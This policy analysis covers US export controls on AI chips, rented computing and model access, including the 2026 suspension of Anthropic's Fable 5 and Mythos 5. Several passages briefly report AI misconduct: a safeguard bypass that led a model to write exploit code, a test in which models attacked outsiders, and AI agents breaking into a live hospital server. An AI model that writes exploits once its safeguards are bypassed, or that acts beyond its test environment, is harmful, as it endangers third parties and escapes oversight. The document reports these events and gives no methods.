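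China has copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It suspended this rule, among other restrictions, in the November truce. The Reagan administration had reasonably worried about such imitation, which came nearly forty years later and relied on China's near-monopoly on rare earths.

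American pressure has worked best when the other government already accepted the rule and the company could not do without American customers or technology. The Toshiba case met both conditions. In the pipeline case, European governments wanted the gas and the contracts, and the United States gave way even though European companies needed American parts. TSMC's dependence on the United States was enough to stop its sales to Huawei, which had no comparable supplier.

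Pressuring a government does less to stop traders outside the coalition. After 2022, Western chips continued to reach Russia through firms in places like Hong Kong and Turkey. Some of these firms were new, small and easy to replace, so blacklisting one had little effect. Banks have far more to lose than such firms. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut foreign banks off from dollar accounts if they handled payments for Russia's military industry, and several Turkish and Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia.

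## Controls on AI chips and rented computing

Most AI data centres outside China depend on American chips, much as TSMC depended on American equipment when it stopped supplying Huawei. The US Commerce Department uses this dependence to regulate data centres in other countries. For years its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), mainly controlled who could buy the chips. Since November 2026, BIS has also controlled who can rent them from foreign data centres.

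### From the 2022 chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips, so Nvidia made a version of its H100 chip for China, the H800, with the same computing speed but slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit, so the H800 needed a licence too. It also extended the licence requirement to chips for any entity with a Chinese parent, wherever that entity was.

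Chinese companies believed they could still rent the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

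The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data, and used about 300 rented Nvidia servers to build a model. The data centre had asked their employer to rent through a Malaysian company, which had three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent company.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, set worldwide controls on advanced chips. It appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Close allies such as Japan and Germany could buy chips fairly freely. Most other countries, including Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap of about 50,000 advanced chips, not counting those going to approved data centre operators. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence. The rule also controlled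 the weights of the most advanced closed models.

A government could double its country's cap by agreeing with Washington on export controls and security standards. The higher cap was a reward for enforcing the rules, but no one knows whether it would have worked. Companies had 120 days to comply, but two days before the deadline, on 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had opposed it, and the European Commission had complained that it divided EU members into favoured and restricted buyers. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

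### The trigger of 12 million units

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides "significant volumes" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among these countries.

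A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of peak computing power that the EU's control list also uses. To score a chip, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip, and

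12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 chips, which matches a rounded score of 16,000 per chip. The limit is the same for the newer H200, which has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. For Nvidia's B200, which scores about 36,000, the limit falls to about 330 chips.

The Malaysian rental in the Wall Street Journal's report would have been well over the limit. If each of the 300 servers held the usual eight chips, the customer was using 2,400. But 750 chips are enough to train a capable model slowly. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about two months. The same run on 750 chips would take about five months, so the limit affects the largest models most.

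The limit applies to the combined total for all the listed companies at a site. Five Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would exceed it, although none would alone. An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up those in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Training one large model this way would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but answering users' requests would work quite well, because requests can go to any site.

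### What suppliers and operators have to check

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a Japanese data centre operator. To ship them without a licence, it must first find out whether listed companies will rent more than the permitted amount. It must also obtain and keep information about the operator's know-your-customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled from a listed country. If the operator can't or won't answer, the server maker has to resolve the problem before going ahead.

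An offshore holding company between a Malaysian tenant and its Chinese parent makes no legal difference, though it may make the parent harder to find. Holland & Knight reads the test for customers as covering control as well as ownership, which makes it broader than the suspended 50% rule for companies on the Entity List. A minority shareholder who appoints most of the board could count as a parent.

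The supplier must also tell the Japanese operator that it needs permission if it later uses the chips for a restricted purpose. If the operator rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned firm a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, although they haven't moved. BIS does this to try to regulate a service using its power over goods. The operator needs the licence, and so does anyone who has acquired the chips second-hand. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

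Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This is weaker than a ban, and WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition these licences would lift. An operator that plans to buy more American chips has a stronger reason to apply than one that already has all the chips it needs.

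The main exception is for computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, as shopping sites and video apps do. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. The operator then has to make sure the customer doesn't use the same chips to train a chatbot, and it is hard to tell from a customer list whether a customer is doing so.

### How many chips reach forbidden buyers

The rule also responds to smuggling. The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count the chips directly, so the researchers used partial evidence, such as press reports of individual deals and advertisements by Chinese resellers, to estimate how likely different totals were. The estimate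 could be too high, because several reports may describe the same chips and an advertisement may be a fraud, or too low, because careful smugglers don't advertise.

A month later the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules that spring. It relied on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, that would be roughly 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 70,000 to 130,000 a year if the pace continued. This is compatible with the CNAS range, but that range is so wide that the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate.

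Trade figures can mislead about where chips go. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address in the year to January 2025, which looked suspicious for a country of six million people. Nvidia said that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, because many customers use offices there to pay for chips that go elsewhere.

Court records cover fewer chips but describe smugglers' methods in more detail. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty over the $160 million network that Gomes describes. According to the US Justice Department, workers in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with sending 400 older A100 chips to China and trying to send newer ones. The shipments went through Malaysia and Thailand, and the American buyer was a company registered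 as an estate agent.

The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and two other men. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that the defendants sent many of them on to China. The men allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to show auditors. If this is proven, counting servers is a poor check, and inspectors would have to switch the machines on or have the chips report their location.

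These allegations are also hard to reconcile with the May 2025 statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The Vanguard USA reports that he resigned in November 2026 in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed.

### Licences for five countries, and a threat to their governments

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

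Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of what it shipped and to whom. An American cloud company's data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, can therefore receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor nearby needs one. BIS can investigate and fine American companies more easily, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently. But smugglers have used American companies too, and the exemption gives American cloud providers a commercial advantage in the countries whose cooperation Washington wants.

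The licence lets BIS put pressure on governments as well as buyers. When officials review an application, they consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review. A Malaysian company may therefore wait longer for its chips because its government has too few inspectors, which gives the company a reason to lobby the government to hire more. The Diffusion Rule's offer of a larger cap would have worked the same way.

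BIS adds a broader threat. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the people involved. The effect on a government can be added to the earlier condition for when a state enforces:

s × H + q × L > c + b.

L is what the country would lose if Washington punished it for lax enforcement, and q is the chance that this happens. In the earlier example, enforcement would have cost the state $80 million a year and spared it $50 million in harm, so it did not enforce. With a 5% yearly chance of punishment, a threatened loss of more than $600 million would make enforcement worthwhile. Malaysia sold the United States about $50 billion worth of goods in 2024, so even a narrow import restriction could cost it that much.

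The weak part is q. The Commerce Department has no equivalent of the FATF's published evaluations. It both investigates and judges, and it may hesitate to punish a country that it needs for other reasons. A government could also decide that finding smugglers is risky, because each prosecution confirms that diversion happens on its territory. BIS could reduce that fear by openly counting prosecutions in a country's favour when it reviews licences.

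Export decisions also depend on interests other than enforcement, as the case of the United Arab Emirates shows. In July 2026 BIS raised the country's export status and let its government and some approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, the reasons included the Emirates' commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States and its support for an American military operation. The Emirates had also promised to invest in American data centres. A country such as Thailand can't easily tell from this case how much its access to chips would improve if it only strengthened enforcement.

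### What Malaysia and Singapore have done

Singapore was the first of the two to prosecute. After an anonymous tip, its police raided 22 locations in February 2025, arrested nine people and charged three men with fraud. The minister for home affairs, K Shanmugam, told reporters in March that the case involved servers worth about $390 million. Dell and Super Micro had supplied them to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. He said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination.

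Two of the men were accused of deceiving the suppliers about who would ultimately receive the servers, a fraud that carries up to 20 years in prison. But Singapore prosecutes only breaches of its own law, and this charge applies only when a buyer has lied. The charge would not cover a company that openly rented chips to a Chinese customer with the supplier's knowledge.

Malaysia instead introduced a new rule. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country must have a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule took effect immediately under the Strategic Trade Act. As of 10 November 2026, the ministry said it had received no evidence of a breach, so the rule had apparently led to no prosecutions in its first sixteen months.

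The absence of cases could mean that few chips leave Malaysia illegally, or that nobody is looking for them. A smuggler who ignores the 30-day notice leaves no record at the ministry, so officials need to know what entered the country. Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose chip imports and power use would help. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site that claims to run 10,000 H100s should use around 13 megawatts at full load, before cooling. If the meter shows only 3 megawatts, the chips may be idle or missing, and officials would have a reason to inspect the site.

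Neither government had generally banned renting chips to Chinese-owned companies, the practice that the American data centre rule covers. Malaysia's trade minister in early 2025, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Although he had formed a task force, he said enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not".

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

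BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. CNAS reported in 2025 that one American export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer could not regularly visit even the larger data centres in the region, and each visit needs the host government's agreement. BIS therefore makes suppliers do much of the checking and punishes the ones that fail.

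This works reasonably well on large companies. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines worth $126 million to a blacklisted Chinese customer through its Korean subsidiary. In June the German company Bosch, which had reported itself, agreed to a penalty of about $36 million for selling foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without the licence required under the foreign direct product rule. Both companies have too much business in the United States to ignore BIS.

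The fine in the Applied Materials case was twice the value of the sales, the most the law allows. A fine at that level deters a company that expects a profit margin m only if the chance of being caught, p, satisfies

2p > m.

A 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter a seller with a 20% margin. A smuggler who sells chips for twice what they cost him has a 50% margin, so his chance of being caught would have to be above 25%, and a front company with no assets can't pay the fine. Prison sentences matter more for such people, but only if they are in a country that will arrest or extradite them. Enforcement also takes time. Applied Materials made its shipments in 2021 and 2022, and chips can be out of date by the time a case that long ends.

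BIS's commitment to the new rule is also in doubt. Its press release says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

### Objections from industry, host states and China

Companies object most strongly to BIS's claim that part of the rule has applied since 2023. BIS says its ban on supplying chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent already covered data centres where such a company rents more than half of the computing power, and it tells companies that broke the ban to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, in National Law Review, mocks this as a prohibition that nobody could see. BIS can point to its guidance of 31 May 2026, which repeated that chips for Chinese-owned companies had needed a licence since before the Diffusion Rule. But that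 guidance doesn't settle whether a rented chip is "for" the tenant, and the agency's earlier advice on cloud computing suggested that it was not.

The same advice weakens the legal basis of the new control. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to extend its powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. A company would find the rule hard to challenge, because the export control statute exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review. It could still argue that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether. Enacting the bill would remove much of this uncertainty.

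Location checks built into the chips would help BIS most with smuggling, but there is less agreement about them. SIA (2026), the American chip industry's trade association, opposes the Chip Security Act because it would require "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms, and fears that foreign customers would trust American chips less. Nvidia has promised to make some overseas cloud providers run tracking software, which suggests that location checks are partly feasible, although such software is easier to remove than a feature of the chip.

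Host states can fairly ask why they should turn away customers whom the United States is willing to supply. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced a policy of allowing H200 sales to approved customers in China. The same day, prosecutors in Texas made public the case against Hao Global for smuggling H100s and H200s. BIS began considering licences for the H200 sales in January 2026. Its rule limits shipments of each product it covers to half the volume sold in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access. BIS can answer that it wants to know who gets the chips, and how many, in both China and Malaysia. But a Malaysian operator could lose a customer to a data centre in China that uses the same chip under an American licence.

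China rejects these controls as an abuse of national security and has threatened companies that obey them. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world might break American rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the measure might be breaking Chinese law on foreign sanctions. If China applied this to rented computing, a Singapore operator with Chinese business could be punished in China for asking whether a tenant has a Chinese parent company, even though the United States could punish it for failing to ask. Most large European companies that faced a similar choice over Iran in 2018 followed American rules.

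A data centre that used only Chinese chips would avoid the choice, and critics warn that the controls will create a market for Huawei abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them to companies in China. As long as Huawei can export so few, operators in Malaysia or Brazil have little alternative to American chips, and the threat of losing them remains strong.

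## Controls on access to the models themselves

A developer that hosts its own model can cut off a customer in seconds, so its home state can keep foreigners from using the model simply by ordering the developer to block them. The United States first used export control law this way on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

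### What the order required, and the reason for it

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that look for weaknesses in important software. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to Fortune (2026).

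The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American export rules count people as foreign unless they are citizens or lawful residents, and companies as foreign unless incorporated in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to give access to a hospital in Lyon, a Canadian student in Boston and some of its own engineers. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in that time, so it cut off every customer.

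The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The concern turned out to come from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

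*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It repeated the exploit test on eight other models, including one of its own small models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them produced the same code. If that is right, foreign attackers cut off from Fable 5 could still get everything in Amazon's report from other models.

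Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. He also said that such a letter doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Outsiders haven't seen the evaluation, so they can't weigh it against Anthropic's tests. They also had some reason to suspect a grudge, because the Pentagon was already trying to exclude Anthropic from its business and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order.

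### How the order ended

The department eased the order two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. For the next four days the government was stricter with Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, than with Mythos 5, which had few, because it could choose who used Mythos 5 but not who used a public product like Fable 5.

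On 30 June the department lifted the requirement for both models. Lutnick's letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests.

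The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. In September Lutnick told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026). That trust helps Anthropic, but his explanation gives a competitor very little idea of what the government would ask of it.

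### Is using a model an export?

The department relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is much narrower than the order, which covered all foreigners, regardless of country.

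A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology does not by itself "release" it. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power to control remote access.

One possible answer for the government is that a foreign rival can distill a hosted model, so access gradually gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review compares this with software. A programmer can sometimes work backwards from a program's object code, the version that computers run, to its source code. But American rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the object code as an export of the source code.

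The other answer, from Rozenshtein, is that some of the model's outputs may be controlled technology. If Fable 5 explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, sending that explanation abroad could be an export even if the model never left the country. This is the better argument, but it covers only certain outputs. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably stop those outputs, so the legal question depends on the dispute over Amazon's report.

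No court has ruled on any of this. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case in early July, after the government withdrew the order. A future order could end the same way, because a developer losing sales every day has good reason to settle before a judge rules. BIS's November chip rule raises a similar question about rented computing.

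Export law fits weights better, since anyone who obtains them has the whole model. But BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced closed models, and removed it in November 2026. A developer installing such a model in a foreign data centre therefore no longer faces a licence requirement specific to weights, though it may need licences for the chips. The department can still write to a single company about its weights, as it did about access. Mayer Brown suggests a published control with technical thresholds instead, so all developers would know which models concern the government.

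### The American pre-release review

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

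OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it started instead with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

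The White House finished the detailed framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. Neither the companies nor the government have to publish the results of a review or say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials examine the models in secure environments, according to leaked details that The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) takes from Axios. On 9 October a new presidential task force added that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

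The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion. A developer can still formally decline the review, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, and the government didn't need to send it a letter. This approach quickly gets a company to follow an access rule, but it does much less to reassure other governments, which can't find out what the rule is or whether a model passed. The review also does not cover open-weight models, so the closest scrutiny falls on models that a developer can still switch off.

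### Britain loses and regains early access

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies to give it access to their models. A government minister told the House of Lords that the institute had both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

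In late September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but this is consistent with the American request because OpenAI had also submitted Astra for review in Washington.

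The American position had some basis. A model that finds unknown weaknesses in software is sensitive before anyone has repaired them, and the institute's own test in July had led models to attack outsiders. However, the official did not cite that test, and the United States could have given its defenders a short head start without keeping a British tester out until the release.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked how durable the agreement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reports. Other countries have less to rely on. A day later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said that outsiders could not tell whether the American framework prevents sharing with foreign governments. A South Korean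 official had told MLex that American intervention in releases such as Mythos was making national AI safety institutes uneasy.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed in July that a new regulator have the power to compel access to models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain could enforce that power by banning the sale of a model if its developer refused access. But it could not easily make an American company hand over a model that Washington had told it to withhold, and the company would probably obey Washington.

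### What the European Union can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission's AI Office to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

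| | Can officials demand a model for testing? | Can they stop people using it? | Can the developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Anthropic | No | Yes, if the users are foreign | The letters set out no procedure |
| US pre-release framework | No | No, but a letter could follow | The executive order creates no right to sue |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | There is no decision to appeal |
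| EU AI Act | Yes, once the model is on the EU market | Yes, within the EU | Yes, in the EU's courts |

Published powers are slower and don't guarantee cooperation. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Developers can also delay or skip a model's EU release if they find the terms too demanding.

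There is also a dispute over whether the AI Act covers the testing that companies do before a release. After the break-ins by AI agents, the Commission reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing that a company deliberately carries out outside the laboratory. That definition does not clearly fit an agent that reaches a live hospital server when no one intended it to leave the laboratory.

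The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model the company has never sold. If a test used a model already on the European market, the Commission could answer that the developer of a high-risk general-purpose model must manage the model's dangers throughout its life. Who is right therefore depends partly on which model was running, and only the companies know that for certain. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers, like rules on sales, start too late for accidents such as the Medicare breach.

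### How companies sort their customers

Developers limited access long before governments ordered them to. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about disinformation, and shared it with selected partners first. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sorted users of their models' strongest hacking abilities into tiers.

| Tier | Who gets in | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| General public, such as Fable 5 | Anyone with an account in a supported country | Block requests, pass them to a weaker model, close the account |
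| Security professionals, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | People or firms that the company has vetted | Allow more security work and withdraw the permission |
| Named partners, such as users of Mythos 5 | Organisations that the company chooses, sometimes with government approval | Relax the safeguards for a known group |

Tiered access makes sense because the same request can come from an attacker or from the owner of the system. It gives defenders more help without giving it to everybody. RUSI criticizes companies for each setting their own criteria and offering no recourse to applicants they turn down. Some security researchers have also complained that they don't understand what kind of access they have received.

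AI companies also restrict access by nationality, mostly through rules about ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic barred firms more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China, even if the firms operate elsewhere. An AI company can check who owns a large business customer by asking for documents and searching company registers. Checking thousands of small accounts is much harder, as the fraudulent accounts Anthropic found in 2026 suggest.

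The June order was harder to comply with because it depended on the nationality of each person using the model. An internet address shows where a connection appears to come from, and a user can easily disguise it. A payment card shows where the bank is. A passport shows citizenship, but a check that accepted only American passports would exclude foreign permanent residents, whom the order allowed. With business customers, the developer may know the employer but not its employees. The letter of 26 June was much easier to comply with because it named organisations and covered their foreign staff, so Anthropic had to recognise only the customer.

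### What refusal costs people in other countries

A state that restricts access too much can also harm people in other countries. Foreign users lose a tool through a decision they had no say in, and safety testers abroad lose the chance to find faults that affect everyone.

The June order is the clearest example, and it did real but limited harm. The public lost Fable 5 for about 18 days and the partner organisations lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, but all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Legion told the court that the loss was "immediate, irreparable and existential" for its business, but it was arguing its own case and soon dropped the suit. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber defences, but nobody has published a count of the weaknesses found late or the attacks that succeeded because defenders lacked Mythos 5. The day after the order, Australian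 researchers and technologists used the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) to ask their government to respond.

The loss from excluding a tester is harder to see. Before Fable 5's release, the British institute was among the groups that spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Finding a weakness would have protected Americans as well as Britons. If only one government tests a model, other countries also have to take that government's word for the results, and the American government doesn't publish its results.

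### Do refused users turn to open models?

Many critics add that restriction drives people to open models. RUSI argues that the June order will encourage other countries to rely on them and invest in their own. Stratfor, a risk consultancy, similarly expects in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the American limits will help Chinese developers sell abroad. A French company that has lost access to a model overnight has good reason to keep a copy of another on its own machines, even a slightly worse one.

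There is little evidence that people have switched from closed models to open ones. RUSI points to national models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, but both projects began before June 2026. It also notes that Qwen, the open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. But people also choose Qwen for reasons such as price and the freedom to adapt it, and download counts don't show whether a user gave up a closed model. A convincing test would compare the use of open models before and after 12 June in countries that lost access, and nobody has produced one. The 18-day shutdown may also have been too short to show much, since companies need longer than that to rebuild their software around a different model.

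The case for restricting access weakens if even a modest share of attackers switch to open models. Suppose a rule refuses 10,000 foreign customers, of whom 10 want to attack someone. If 4 of the 10 switch to a good enough open model, the rule stops 6 attackers and refuses 9,990 honest people, or 1,665 for each attacker stopped. The rule is then worth having only if stopping an attacker prevents more than 1,665 times the harm that refusal does to an honest customer. If 8 attackers switch, that figure rises to 4,995. The rule's total harm may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the honest people can switch as well. It may also be larger, because attackers who switch escape the developer's monitoring. Anthropic caught the espionage group in 2025 through such monitoring.

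The case for restriction is therefore strongest when no other model can do the same thing. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model. If open models are some months behind, keeping Mythos 5 from the public gives defenders those months to repair their software, which helps people abroad as well as Americans. A home state with credible evidence of such a danger may even have a due diligence duty to other states to restrict the model. The case for restricting Fable 5 was much weaker, at least on the evidence Anthropic published, because a foreigner who lost access could still use a Chinese model to write the same exploit.

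Restricting access by organisation would also burden honest users less than restricting it by nationality. An American list of approved organisations that included foreign hospitals, electricity companies and government testers would still delay attackers while letting defenders in other countries use the model. In the June case, Anthropic first restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the government lifted the order.

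## Proposals to make states enforce AI access rules

The United States can press Malaysia over chips, but no worldwide treaty obliges states to enforce access rules on their own AI companies. Researchers have drafted schemes that would create this obligation. Each scheme must specify what it controls, what law member states must pass and who checks that they apply it. It must also include a penalty for failure, a reward for joining and a policy towards states that stay out.

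### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. Certified countries would stop selling AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones, and would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. The scheme would not cover military and intelligence systems.

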